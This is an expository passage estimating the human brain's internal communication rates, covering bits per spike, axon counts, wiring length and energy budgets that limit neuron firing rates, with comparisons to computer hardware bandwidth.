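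These results can be used to check the coin-toss formula. Strong and colleagues calculated that a neuron firing 40 times a second has an entropy of at most 178 bits per second with 3-millisecond steps. The measured value was nearly nine-tenths of that, so treating the steps as independent causes only a small error for this neuron. However, the formula's result is still about twice the useful information.

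The researchers also varied the time step from 800 milliseconds down to 2. At 800 milliseconds they were just counting spikes, about thirty at a time, and the entropy was about a fortieth of its value at 2 milliseconds. The information about the movement stayed at roughly half the entropy at every step size. Timing therefore matters a great deal until the steps are shorter than the typical gap between spikes. After that, each halving of the step adds only about one bit of entropy per spike, as the formula predicts.

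Multiplying the information in a single spike by the firing rate can also underestimate the total. *Symbols and synergy in a neural code* reports another H1 experiment, in which a single spike carried 1.53 bits. At 37 spikes per second, independent spikes would have carried 56 bits per second, but the spikes actually carried 75. The other 19 bits per second came from patterns of several spikes, such as the length of the gap between two spikes.

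A laboratory screen is also a poor substitute for what a fly normally sees. *Entropy and information in neural spike trains: Progress on the sampling problem* describes an experiment in which researchers placed a fly outside among bushes and rotated it on a motor at speeds typical of flight. They estimated that the neuron's responses under these natural conditions were precise to about 1 millisecond or better.

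There is some evidence that these results extend beyond flies. Strong and colleagues analysed three minutes of existing data from motion-sensitive cells in a monkey's visual cortex and found about 2 bits per spike. Zheng and Meister give a range of 1 to 4 bits per spike for many types of neuron, with about 2 being typical across species and a wide range of firing rates. Rice University's *'Rhythm beats volume'* describes recordings in which the millisecond timing of spikes represented what an animal saw more stably than spike counts over several seconds did.

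Two bits per spike is much less than the 10 or 11 that the formula gives for a neuron firing once a second. Noise explains some of the gap. Experimenters also often study neurons that fire quickly, whose spikes have less entropy each. But some of what looks like noise may be information about something other than the stimulus. As Zheng and Meister point out, a monkey's neuron might respond differently because the monkey has an itch on its head, which the experimenter can't see or control. The information that spikes carry is therefore at least what they carry about the stimulus, and at most their entropy.

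### The retina and the optic nerve

Zheng and Meister also estimate how much information the eye can send to the brain. Their figures are rough calculations of capacity, not direct recordings of the whole eye.

They start with the cones, the cells responsible for most everyday vision. A cone produces a continuous voltage instead of spikes. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about 1 millivolt, so it can take about 100 distinguishable values, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for noisy continuous signals then gives the capacity:

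log2(100²) × 20 ≈ 270 bits per second

One eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of 1.6 billion bits per second.

The retina processes these signals before they leave the eye. About a million axons run through each optic nerve, and strong stimuli can make them fire at an average of 50 spikes per second. At 2 bits per spike, the nerve can carry about 100 million bits per second, or a sixteenth of the cones' capacity. The coin-toss formula gives 286 bits per second for each axon at that firing rate, which would make the nerve's total nearly three times as high. The gap between entropy and measured information is therefore fairly modest for neurons that fire this fast.

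### From one neuron to the whole brain

Multiplying the entropy of one neuron by 86 billion gives an estimate for the human brain. With the same range of average firing rates as the TEPS estimate, 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the results are:

- low: 8.6 × 10^10 × 1.5 = 1.3 × 10^11 bits per second
- high: 8.6 × 10^10 × 20.8 = 1.8 × 10^12 bits per second

These are source bits, and they amount to between 16 billion and 220 billion bytes per second. A single H100 can read from its memory at 15 times the higher rate. If each spike carried 2 bits instead, the brain's total would be only 1.7 × 10^10 to 3.4 × 10^11 bits per second.

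The calculation gives every neuron the same firing rate, but Marblestone and colleagues note that a small minority of neurons often sends most of the spikes. This unevenness reduces the total information only modestly. At an average of 1 spike per second, the total falls by about 6% if a tenth of the neurons send half of all spikes, and by about 30% if they send all of them.

Adding up the information from each neuron as if they all fired independently could cause a larger error. When two neurons tend to fire together, seeing one fire makes a spike from the other less surprising, so the pair carries less information than the sum of the two. Suppose two neurons each fire 5 times a second, and half of each one's spikes coincide with a spike from the other. Their separate entropies add up to 91 bits per second, but their joint entropy is only 76. Ten neurons that always fired together would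 have a joint entropy of 45 bits per second, a tenth of the sum of their separate entropies.

Marblestone and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores this effect, and that signals from many cells together might compress much further than signals from each cell alone. The size of the correction for the whole brain is unknown. It may be small in the retina, since Zheng and Meister report that each point in the visual field has just one neuron of each type, with little overlap. But researchers who study the prefrontal or motor cortex can often summarise the activity of very large numbers of neurons with two or three variables. Zheng and Meister suspect this is partly an artefact of the experiments, because when an animal spends the whole session choosing between the same two options, its brain has little else to represent.

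A computer would gain from this redundancy only if it first brought the signals of many neurons to one place and compressed them together. A simple simulation might well send more than the sum of the neurons' separate entropies. Labelling each spike with the 37-bit number of the neuron that sent it would use about three times the 11.4 bits that the formula gives for a neuron firing once a second.

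The low end of the estimate is close, by coincidence, to the "minimal whole brain data rate" of 100 billion bits per second from Marblestone and colleagues. Their figure is for a mouse, which has about 75 million neurons, and it describes the output of a recording device that would check every neuron 1,000 times a second and produce one bit each time, whether or not the neuron had fired. That comes to 75 billion bits per second, which they rounded up. By the coin-toss formula, the same neurons firing once a second would have a total entropy of less than 1 billion bits per second. Recording a human brain in this way would produce 86 trillion bits per second, roughly 50 to 700 times the estimate of the brain's own traffic.

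### Source bits and delivered bits

Dividing AI Impacts's range for the number of synapses by 86 billion neurons gives an average of 2,100 to 3,700 outgoing synapses per neuron. Delivered bits are counted at every synapse, so they exceed source bits by the same factor and total 2.7 × 10^14 to 6.7 × 10^15 per second. This is an upper limit because synapses sometimes fail to pass on a spike.

The choice between source bits and delivered bits explains much of the apparent conflict between published figures:

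| Estimate | Bits per second | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Martins and colleagues | 5.5 × 10^16 | Human brain, at every synapse |
| Coin-toss formula, delivered bits | 2.7 × 10^14 to 6.7 × 10^15 | Human brain, at every synapse |
| Coin-toss formula, source bits | 1.3 × 10^11 to 1.8 × 10^12 | Human brain, once per spike |
| Christiano, in Open Philanthropy's notes | about 8 × 10^11 | Human brain, short-distance traffic, apparently once per spike |
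| Marblestone and colleagues | 10^11 | Mouse brain, output of a recording device |

The figure from Martins and colleagues is nearly 70,000 times Christiano's. Counting at synapses accounts for a factor of 2,100 to 3,700. Different assumptions about firing rates, synapse numbers and bits per spike could easily explain the remaining factor of about 20 to 30.

All of an axon's synapses receive the same message, so delivered bits contain no more information than source bits. In a computer, traffic on the links between processors could be much closer to the source bits than to the delivered bits, since one copy of a spike can serve many receiving neurons. Inside each processor, the program still has to fetch a whole weight for every synapse the spike reaches, however little information the spike carries. The number of synaptic events is therefore a better guide to that work than either total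 in bits.

### Behaviour at 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister are best known for estimating that human behaviour has an information rate of only about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

Researchers measure the information in behaviour by choosing a task and counting only the differences between actions that affect the result. For example, a skilled typist types 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The force of each keystroke also varies, but it isn't counted because it doesn't affect the text.

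Other tasks give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, and one record holder memorised an arrangement in about 5.5 seconds before solving the cube blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Another record holder memorised the order of a deck of cards at 17.7 bits per second. Rates in the survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

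Speech shows how much an estimate of the information rate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites one study that found about 39 bits per second in the sounds of speech and another that found about 13 in the words. Zheng and Meister include the higher figure in their survey but say the true rate is lower, because the calculation doesn't account for much of the redundancy in language.

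The brain's internal traffic, at 1.3 × 10^11 to 1.8 × 10^12 source bits per second, is at least ten billion times the rate for behaviour. The two figures are consistent because the first measures signals between neurons and the second measures choices between actions. Flies show a similar gap. Zheng and Meister calculated an information rate of 0.62 bits per second from published measurements of how a tethered fly tries to turn when its surroundings rotate. A single fly neuron, H1, carries about a hundred times as much information about the same kind of motion.

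Most of the published replies concern what should count as behaviour. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, considers the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thinks that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's article *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Sauerbrei and Pruszynski later published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*.

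Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but takes it to measure only "the slowest and most compressed part of the full system". Someone solving a Rubik's cube may make only a few decisions a second about which face to turn. Each turn also requires positioning the fingers, coordinating muscles and correcting the grip by touch, but none of this adds to the count because it all serves the same decision. Jiang also notes that the existing measurements all rely on people acting through their bodies, so they don't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or ideas.

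Other neuroscientists are more supportive. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, whom Zheng and Meister thank for comments on their paper, told Scientific American that nature seems to have built a speed limit into conscious thought.

This disagreement has little effect on estimates of the brain's internal communication. Even if counting unconscious processes raised the rate for behaviour a thousandfold, the low estimate of internal traffic would still be more than ten million times higher than the rate for behaviour. A machine with a low output rate may also need a lot of internal communication. Zheng and Meister give the example of AlexNet, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. To produce a 10-bit answer, it has to process a 1.2-million-bit image with 650,000 artificial neurons.

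The slow rate of behaviour could still mean that the brain uses far more neurons, and moves far more information, than its tasks require. Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that slow, one-at-a-time thinking should need billions of neurons. They cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make simple visual decisions. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons. If the human brain is oversized in this way, an AI could match its abilities with much less internal communication.

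But Zheng and Meister also suggest a reason why the brain might need so many neurons. People switch between thousands of small tasks a day, sometimes several times a second, and each switch requires the brain to send different information to different places. Controlling this routing might occupy a large share of the neurons, in which case much of the traffic would be necessary. Most experiments use tasks too simple to test this idea, so they propose recording from the brain while it switches rapidly between natural tasks.

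## How far the signals travel

A total in bits doesn't measure how far each message travels, but sending a message further takes more axon and more time. Computers also move data more slowly over longer distances. According to Christiano in Open Philanthropy's notes, Nvidia's V100, an older AI chip, can exchange about 10^12 bytes per second with its own memory, but only 3 × 10^11 with anything further away.

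Longer axons take up more volume, especially when their signals must arrive quickly. Many long axons are wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulator, and in these axons a spike's speed is proportional to the axon's diameter, as Karbowski (2003) notes in *How does connectivity between cortical areas depend on brain size?* A myelinated axon ten times as long must therefore be ten times as thick to deliver a spike with the same delay, which gives it 100 times the cross-section and 1,000 times the volume.

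Longer axons only partly make up for the extra distance. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* that long-range fibres in the human brain are thicker than short ones and have more myelin. But even the axons that cross between the hemispheres are thin, with median diameters of 0.5 to 0.6 thousandths of a millimetre in *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*. Long-distance connections therefore take up more space, and their signals still arrive later.

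### The length of the wiring

AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain* puts the total length of the brain's axons and dendrites at about 850,000 km. Roughly 80% of this is local wiring and 20% is long-range.

The study estimated the local wiring of the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in two ways. The first used microscope measurements of rodent cortex, which imply 10 to 40 mm of axon and 4 mm of dendrite per neuron. Using the lowest axon length, the total for the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex is about 220,000 km. The second used digital reconstructions of 2,130 human pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, and gave 240,000 to 310,000 km.

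These results agree less well than they seem to. An axon length of 40 mm would raise the first estimate to about 700,000 km. Only 243 of the reconstructed cells included any axon, and many of those axons were incomplete. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, adds about 400,000 km, mostly from 50 billion granule cells with 6.6 mm of fibre each.

The long-range figure is based on white matter, the tissue beneath the cortex that consists mostly of myelinated axons. In a 2003 study, Marner and colleagues measured the length of myelinated fibre in needle samples from preserved brains and scaled up to the whole volume of white matter. This gave 149,000 km in women and 176,000 km in men. AI Impacts counts all of this as long-range, although some short fibres have myelin too.

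McCaslin (2018), who did the research for AI Impacts, wrote that the lengths "can't really tell you anything on their own". Estimating traffic also requires the number of axons that cover each distance.

### Axons between the hemispheres and between cortical areas

The easiest place to count long-range axons is the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres. It has clear edges, its axons run side by side, and almost none of them join or leave between the hemispheres. Rosen and Halgren (2022), in *An estimation of the absolute number of axons*, multiplied the density of axons seen under a microscope by the bundle's average cross-section in brain scans of 1,065 people:

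370,000 axons per mm² × 689 mm² ≈ 2.6 × 10^8 axons

A lower published density, 283,000 per mm², would give about 200 million axons. AI Impacts uses a similar range of 200 to 250 million. *The Axon-Myelin Unit in Development and Degenerative Disease*, a review, gives about 800 million, but that would require three times the density Rosen and Halgren give.

Counting the axons between areas of the same hemisphere is harder because they join and leave bundles along the way. Rosen and Halgren used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves in tissue. Water moves most easily along fibres, so software can trace their likely paths, but the number of traced paths isn't the number of axons. The researchers used the corpus callosum to estimate the ratio, about two axons per traced path, and applied it to all the connections between 360 areas of the cortex.

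The total was 2.4 × 10^9 axons. At most 22% of the cortex's pyramidal cells therefore send an axon out of their own area, and at most 11% send one beyond the adjacent area. About 6,200 axons connect a typical pair of areas in the same hemisphere, and about 1,300 connect a typical pair in opposite hemispheres. Only about 58,000 connect the core parts of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, which are both important for language. Hilgetag and Zikopoulos (2022) call the numbers "astoundingly small" in *The highways and byways of the brain*, a commentary on the study.

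Rosen and Halgren consider the counts for individual pairs of areas accurate to within a factor of about ten. Their total of 2.4 billion axons is more certain because the axons have to fit inside the skull. At the measured density and the traced lengths, they would fill 96% of the white matter, so the true number can't be much higher unless the axons are packed more tightly. It could be lower, since a different method of tracing paths gave only 840 million.

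Dividing the total volume of these axons by the average cross-sectional area of one gives a combined length of about 159,000 km, within the range that Marner and colleagues measured. The average axon would be 66 mm long. AI Impacts attributed only about 50,000 km to long-range connections within the cortex because it assumed about as many long axons run within the hemispheres as between them. Rosen and Halgren's count suggests about eight times as many run within the hemispheres as between them.

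### Wiring in larger brains

In species with larger brains, each neuron connects to a smaller fraction of the others, so the number of connections grows more slowly than the square of the number of neurons. Karbowski calculates that the chance of a connection between two cortical neurons is about 170 times lower in a human than in a rat. The chance of a connection between two cortical areas falls much less, from 30% in a mouse to 8% in a human under one plausible assumption about axon length, and barely at all under another.

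Karbowski also derived a formula for the cost of keeping a growing cortex well connected:

white matter ÷ grey matter ∝ G^−0.1 × K³ × Q^1.5 ÷ T²

G is the volume of grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the neurons and synapses), K is the number of cortical areas, Q is the chance that two areas are connected, and T is the delay between them. K grows roughly as G^0.4. If Q and T stayed the same, a tenfold increase in grey matter would raise the ratio of white to grey matter about 13-fold. With Karbowski's estimates of how Q falls and T rises in larger brains, the ratio only doubles. Larger brains therefore save a lot of space by having fewer and slower direct connections, though the estimates of axon length behind this result come from only four species.

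Brain scans show the same trend. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 primate species whose brains differ in size by a factor of 350. White matter makes up 37% of the cerebrum in a galago, a small nocturnal primate, and 48% in a human. But the surface of the cortex grows faster than the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that connects the two hemispheres. A galago has 1 cm² of corpus callosum for every 90 cm² of cortex, and a human has 1 cm² for every 211. Connections no longer than a fifth of the brain's length make up 36% of the total in galagos and 60% in humans.

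*Structural Attributes and Principles of the Neocortical Connectome in the Marmoset Monkey* reports that in mice, marmosets and macaques, the number of connections falls exponentially with distance, and the typical connection length grows as about the 0.23 power of grey matter volume. A brain with 1,000 times the volume is 10 times as long, but at this rate its typical connection is only about 5 times as long.

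*Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports that primates have less white matter than rodents with a similar number of cortical neurons. The amount of long-range wiring in a brain therefore partly depends on the resources that wiring requires. The human brain shows that human abilities are possible with few long-range connections, but a machine that needs fewer resources for each connection might benefit from having more of them.

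### Christiano's three tiers

Christiano divided the brain's communication into three tiers by distance:

- **Across the brain:** 10^9 bytes per second.
- **Within a neighbourhood:** 10^11 bytes per second, with each neuron able to reach about 10 million others nearby.
- **At very short range:** a larger amount, for which he gave no figure.

He based these on the total length of axons and dendrites and on a rate of about 10 bits per second for each fibre, which assumes one spike per second timed to the millisecond. The notes describe the figures as "bounds" he thinks likely but don't specify whether they are upper or lower bounds. Carlsmith, who took part in the conversations, wrote that he had not vetted estimates of this kind and included them mainly to prompt further work.

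The notes don't include the calculation for the first tier, but they list roughly 10^8 axons crossing the corpus callosum. At 10 bits per second each, these axons carry 10^9 bits, or about 1.3 × 10^8 bytes, per second, which is an eighth of Christiano's figure. The rest has to come from long axons that stay within one hemisphere or connect the cortex to other parts of the brain, or from more axons in the corpus callosum than the notes list.

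The notes also say that callosal axons make up "a significant fraction" of the length of all axons, but AI Impacts's figures don't support this. At an average length of 10 cm, 10^8 axons add up to 10,000 km, or about 6% of the long-range wiring and 1% of all wiring. Even with Rosen and Halgren's higher count, the shares are only about 16% and 3%.

Christiano's totals hold up better than this claim. The table applies his 10 bits per second to the published counts of axons and neurons.

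| What is counted | Number | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum, Christiano's count | 1 × 10^8 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| Corpus callosum, Rosen and Halgren | 2.6 × 10^8 | 3.3 × 10^8 |
| Axons between cortical areas, other tracing method | 8.4 × 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| Axons between cortical areas that aren't adjacent | 1.2 × 10^9 | 1.5 × 10^9 |
| Axons between all cortical areas | 2.4 × 10^9 | 3.0 × 10^9 |
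| All neurons in the brain | 8.6 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^11 |

The three counts of axons between cortical areas give 1 to 3 times Christiano's figure for the first tier. Firing rates are also uncertain. If neurons average between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, each axon carries about 1.5 to 21 bits per second, so every figure in the table could be anywhere from half to about seven times the true value.

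The last row matches the second tier, which suggests that Christiano counted each neuron's output once, as source bits. More than half of the brain's neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, so this tier depends heavily on how often those cells fire. The cortex's 16 billion neurons would send only about 2 × 10^10 bytes per second.

A neighbourhood of 10 million neurons is also realistic. Rosen and Halgren estimate that about 92,300 neurons lie beneath each square millimetre of cortex, so 10 million occupy a patch about 10 mm across. In AI Impacts's reconstructions, the longest branches of a pyramidal cell's local axon extend about 4 mm from the cell body, and a circle with that radius contains about 5 million neurons. But a neuron has only a few thousand outgoing synapses, so it contacts a tiny fraction of the neurons within its reach.

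### The midline as a cut through a network

Engineers often describe the network of a large computer by its bisection bandwidth. To find it, they split the processors into two halves and add up the bandwidth of all the links between the halves, using whichever split gives the smallest total. A program that has to move data from one half to the other takes at least as long as the amount of data divided by this bandwidth.

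The two hemispheres are a natural place to apply this measure because, according to Rosen and Halgren, more than 99% of the axons between the left and right cortex run through the corpus callosum. Counting its axons therefore includes nearly all those that cross the cut. At 10 bits per second each, 2.6 × 10^8 axons carry about 330 million bytes per second, counting both directions. Firing rates of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second would give 50 to 700 million bytes per second.

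This is little traffic by the standards of modern networks. A simulation that ran each hemisphere on a separate machine would also have to label every spike with the axon it came from, which takes 28 bits. If each axon fired once per second, the labels would total about 7 billion bits per second. One 10-gigabit network cable could carry that, though the spikes would still have to arrive on time.

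Relatively few axons cross the midline of the brain. Dividing the 360 cortical areas into two equal groups at random would cut about half of the 2.4 billion axons between areas, about five times as many as the corpus callosum contains. A division between the front and back of the brain might cut even fewer than the midline does, but neither Christiano nor Rosen and Halgren looked for the division that cuts the fewest. The count also covers only the cortex, and the two sides of the brain exchange signals through deeper structures as well.

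A large simulation would run on thousands of chips, so it would need many more cuts. Putting each of the 360 cortical areas on its own machine would cut all 2.4 billion axons, about nine times as many as cross the midline. Each machine would handle only about 17 million bytes per second, counting both incoming and outgoing signals. The real figure would be higher because diffusion MRI misses many of the short fibres between adjacent areas.

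### Signals other than spikes

All of these figures assume that spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance communication. Carlsmith reviewed the alternatives, including neuromodulators, glia and gap junctions, mainly to decide whether they would add much to an estimate in FLOP/s. The properties he considered also limit how much information each one can carry. Neuromodulators are chemicals that regulate whole groups of neurons, and many spread by diffusion. Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and gap junctions are channels that let charged atoms flow directly from one cell to another.

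| Channel | Speed | Precision | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuromodulators and other diffusing chemicals | Often hundreds of milliseconds to minutes | Usually groups of cells | Widespread, but some need about 400 spikes per release |
| Glia | About 0.1 seconds at best, often several seconds | Sometimes a single synapse | About as many glia as neurons, but only some of them seem to signal |
| Gap junctions | Under a millisecond | Two specific cells | Rarer than ordinary synapses, but possibly active all the time |
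| Electric fields | Unclear | Groups of cells | Unclear |

Slow, infrequent signals can't carry much information. Carlsmith cites a study in which cells released one packet of the hormone oxytocin every few seconds. If a cell releases a packet every three seconds on average, and the receiving cells can detect its arrival time to the nearest second, the coin-toss formula for spikes gives 0.9 bits per second. That is less than a tenth of the figure for a neuron that fires once a second. The true amount would probably be lower, because packets from many cells mix before they reach their targets.

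Electric fields are fast enough to influence when neurons fire, but their effects are small. In the experiments that Carlsmith cites, the fields changed a neuron's voltage by less than 0.5 millivolts, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. Noise in a living brain may mask an effect that small.

Glia are harder to dismiss, because glia called astrocytes can detect activity at a single synapse, and in zebrafish they help the animal give up on actions that aren't working. But Carlsmith cites an estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia handled most of the brain's information.

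Gap junctions are the clearest exception because they are both fast and precise. They also pass on small voltage changes continuously, without waiting for a spike. If a simulation updated each gap junction every millisecond and each ordinary synapse once a second, gap junction updates would outnumber synapse updates unless there were about 1,000 times fewer gap junctions than synapses. Because gap junctions only link cells that touch, they could add a lot to communication at very short range but very little to traffic across the brain.

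Christiano argues more generally that the brain probably wouldn't devote so much energy and space to axons if it had a better way to send signals. This is persuasive for long distances, where no known alternative is both fast and precise. Carlsmith's view that the other channels are secondary relies mostly on how neuroscientists treat them, and he acknowledges that their treatment could reflect outdated assumptions or the limits of current experiments.

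### Where communication becomes computation

The third tier has no figure partly because it is unclear what to count. A synapse changes the voltage in a small part of a dendrite, and this change travels to the cell body. In AI Impacts's sample of pyramidal cells, a typical dendritic branch ends about 0.18 mm from the cell body. On the way, the signal combines with signals from thousands of other synapses, and the result determines whether the neuron fires.

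Signals carry information along the dendrite, so their travel could count as communication. The dendrite also adds the inputs together along the way, which is the main calculation in most simple models of a neuron. An average neuron has 2,100 to 3,700 incoming synapses. If each delivers 10 bits per second, the neuron receives 21,000 to 37,000 bits per second and sends out about 10. Most of the incoming bits are lost along the dendrite, and no point on it separates moving the information from processing it.

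Counting the distance signals travel along dendrites could greatly increase the total, measured as bits multiplied by distance. The brain's 159,000 km of long-range axons, at 10 bits per second, come to about 1.6 × 10^9 bit-metres per second. If the signal from each synapse travels 0.1 mm along a dendrite and keeps its 10 bits the whole way, the dendrites come to between 1.8 × 10^11 and 3.2 × 10^11 bit-metres per second, more than 100 times as much. The figure could be far lower if the bits count only until the signals merge. Dendrites could therefore account for nearly all of the brain's communication or a much smaller share, depending on which counting rule is used, and measurement cannot settle that choice.

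## What the brain's energy budget shows

Counts of synaptic events and estimates of source bits both depend on the average firing rate. Recordings are a poor guide to that rate because electrodes tend to pick up the most active neurons. Energy use gives another way to estimate it, since every spike uses energy. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). An energy budget divides the brain's share among its processes. Such budgets are also the main evidence that the brain uses far more energy for communication than for computation.

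### From ions to watts

Brain cells run on ATP, a molecule they make from glucose and oxygen. When a neuron fires or receives a signal, sodium ions flow into it. Pumps in the membrane then push them out, using one molecule of ATP for every three ions. Researchers can therefore calculate the energy needed to remove the sodium from the amount of charge that enters the cell. Attwell and Laughlin (2001) used this method to build a detailed energy budget for rodent grey matter, and Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled it up to the human cortex.

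Lennie's figures for one spike are:

1. The axon leads to 17,500 synapses. Half of them fail to pass the signal on, which leaves 8,750.
2. At each of these, 6.7 × 10^-14 coulombs of charge enters the receiving cell. That is about 420,000 sodium ions, which take 140,000 molecules of ATP to remove. For all the synapses together, the total is 1.2 × 10^9.
3. The spike moves 3.8 × 10^-10 coulombs into the axon itself, which takes another 7.9 × 10^8 molecules to reverse. It also spreads into the cell body and dendrites, adding about 6% to the total cost of the spike.
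4. Releasing and recycling the chemicals that cross the synapses takes 2.1 × 10^8.

The total is about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. Lennie's figure of 17,500 synapses per neuron is much higher than the whole-brain average of 2,100 to 3,700 because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum.

*Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy supplied by one molecule of ATP at about 20 kT, where kT is the typical energy of random thermal motion. At body temperature, 20 kT is 8.6 × 10^-20 joules, so a spike uses about 2 × 10^-10 joules. Lennie estimates that the whole cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP a minute, which comes to 4.9 watts. The cortex's 44% share of the brain's usual 20 watts is higher, at nearly 9 watts, because it measures the energy in glucose, only about half of which ends up in ATP.

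### How energy limits the firing rate

Lennie estimated the energy available for spikes by subtraction. Ion pumps use about half of the cortex's ATP, or 1.7 × 10^21 molecules a minute. Maintaining the resting voltage of neurons and other cells takes 1.3 × 10^21 of these, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20. Dividing by 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons and by the 2.2 × 10^9 molecules that the pumps use per spike gives the average firing rate:

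3.9 × 10^20 ÷ (60 × 1.9 × 10^10 × 2.2 × 10^9) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

In Lennie's energy budget, spikes and their effects use 13% of the cortex's energy. AI Impacts cites the same paper but gives the figure as 23%.

The result is what remains after subtracting two large numbers, so a modest error in either one changes it a lot. If the pumps used 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second. At 60% it would rise to 0.30. The highest published figure for the cortex's glucose use gives 0.51, and combining several assumptions that all lower the energy needed per spike gives 0.94.

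An upper limit on the average firing rate is easier to establish. If each spike uses as much energy as Lennie estimates, one extra spike per second from every cortical neuron would use about 80% as much energy as the whole cortex uses now. Even if the cortex used all its energy for spikes, its neurons could average only about 1.2 spikes per second. Lennie calculates that a rate of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the entire brain normally uses, and a rate of 13 would take more than the entire body uses.

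Recordings often show much higher rates. Neurons in monkeys performing tasks can briefly fire up to 100 times a second. Lennie also cites unpublished recordings from 230 neurons in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques, which averaged 3 spikes per second while the animals looked at uniform light. Both results fit a low average if few neurons are active at once. If a strong signal is 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the cortex has enough energy for 1 neuron in 312 to send such a signal at any moment, provided the rest are silent.

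Glucose use in visual cortex provides a partial check. It rises by about 50% when a person goes from darkness to viewing a flickering, detailed scene. Lennie calculates that this increase could support 1 neuron in 63 firing at 50 spikes per second, or 1 in 25 if the neurons already averaged 3 spikes per second at rest.

The brain's total energy use varies little with mental effort. Jamadar and colleagues (2025) report that performing a task adds only about 5% to resting consumption. So although individual neurons can fire far above their average rate, the brain's total traffic at busy moments is probably close to its average.

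### Revised budgets and higher firing rates

Attwell and Laughlin attributed 47% of the energy they counted in rodents to spikes, 34% to the effects of signals on receiving cells, 13% to resting voltages and 3% to recycling the neurotransmitter glutamate. Later experiments showed that spikes in mammals use less energy than this budget assumed, so Howarth and colleagues recalculated it in *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012). According to the review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, the sodium that enters during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum.

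The older budgets probably also underestimated how much energy synapses use. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* attributes this to an assumption that synapses release neurotransmitter less often than they do. In more recent work, synapses account for most of the energy, and *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* puts their share of the brain's total at 80%.

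These corrections have opposite effects on Lennie's estimate of the firing rate. If sending spikes along axons and dendrites took no energy, the same energy budget would support about 0.27 spikes per second. If only 20% of synapses failed to pass on a spike, instead of 50%, Lennie calculates that the rate would be 0.12. The corrections therefore change how the energy divides between axons and synapses much more than they change the firing rate.

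In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2017) estimated a much higher rate, about 1.2 spikes a second for excitatory neurons. They built an energy budget from the properties of individual cells and compared it with brain scans, electrical recordings and measurements that track labelled carbon through the brain's chemistry. They estimated that signalling uses about 70% of the energy in the awake, resting cortex. At Lennie's figure for energy use per spike, 70% of the cortex's ATP would support 0.9 spikes per second, if all of that energy rises and falls with firing. The larger share for signalling therefore explains most of the difference between the two estimates. The estimate from Yu and colleagues probably deserves more weight, because they checked it against measurements of signalling instead of relying on the energy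 left over after other uses.

Comparisons between species also suggest that human neurons fire slowly. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40% across six species of rodents and primates, including humans. But Lennie estimates that a spike uses 3.3 times as much energy in a human cortical neuron as in a rat's, so human neurons should fire less often. Yu and colleagues found that they fire at about a quarter of the rate in rats.

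The table applies these rates to the cortex, using Lennie's figures of 19 billion neurons and 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. The last column uses the coin-toss formula with 1-millisecond steps.

| Basis for the firing rate | Spikes per second | Synaptic events per second | Source bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lennie, pumps use 40% of energy | 0.02 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 6.5 × 10^9 |
| Lennie, best estimate | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10^13 | 4.3 × 10^10 |
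| Lennie, cheap spikes | 0.94 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| Yu and colleagues | 1.2 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^11 |

Every row but the first falls within the TEPS estimate of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14. The top of that range assumes 2 spikes per second, which looks unlikely for the cortex because, by Lennie's estimate of the ATP used per spike, that rate would take more ATP than the cortex has.

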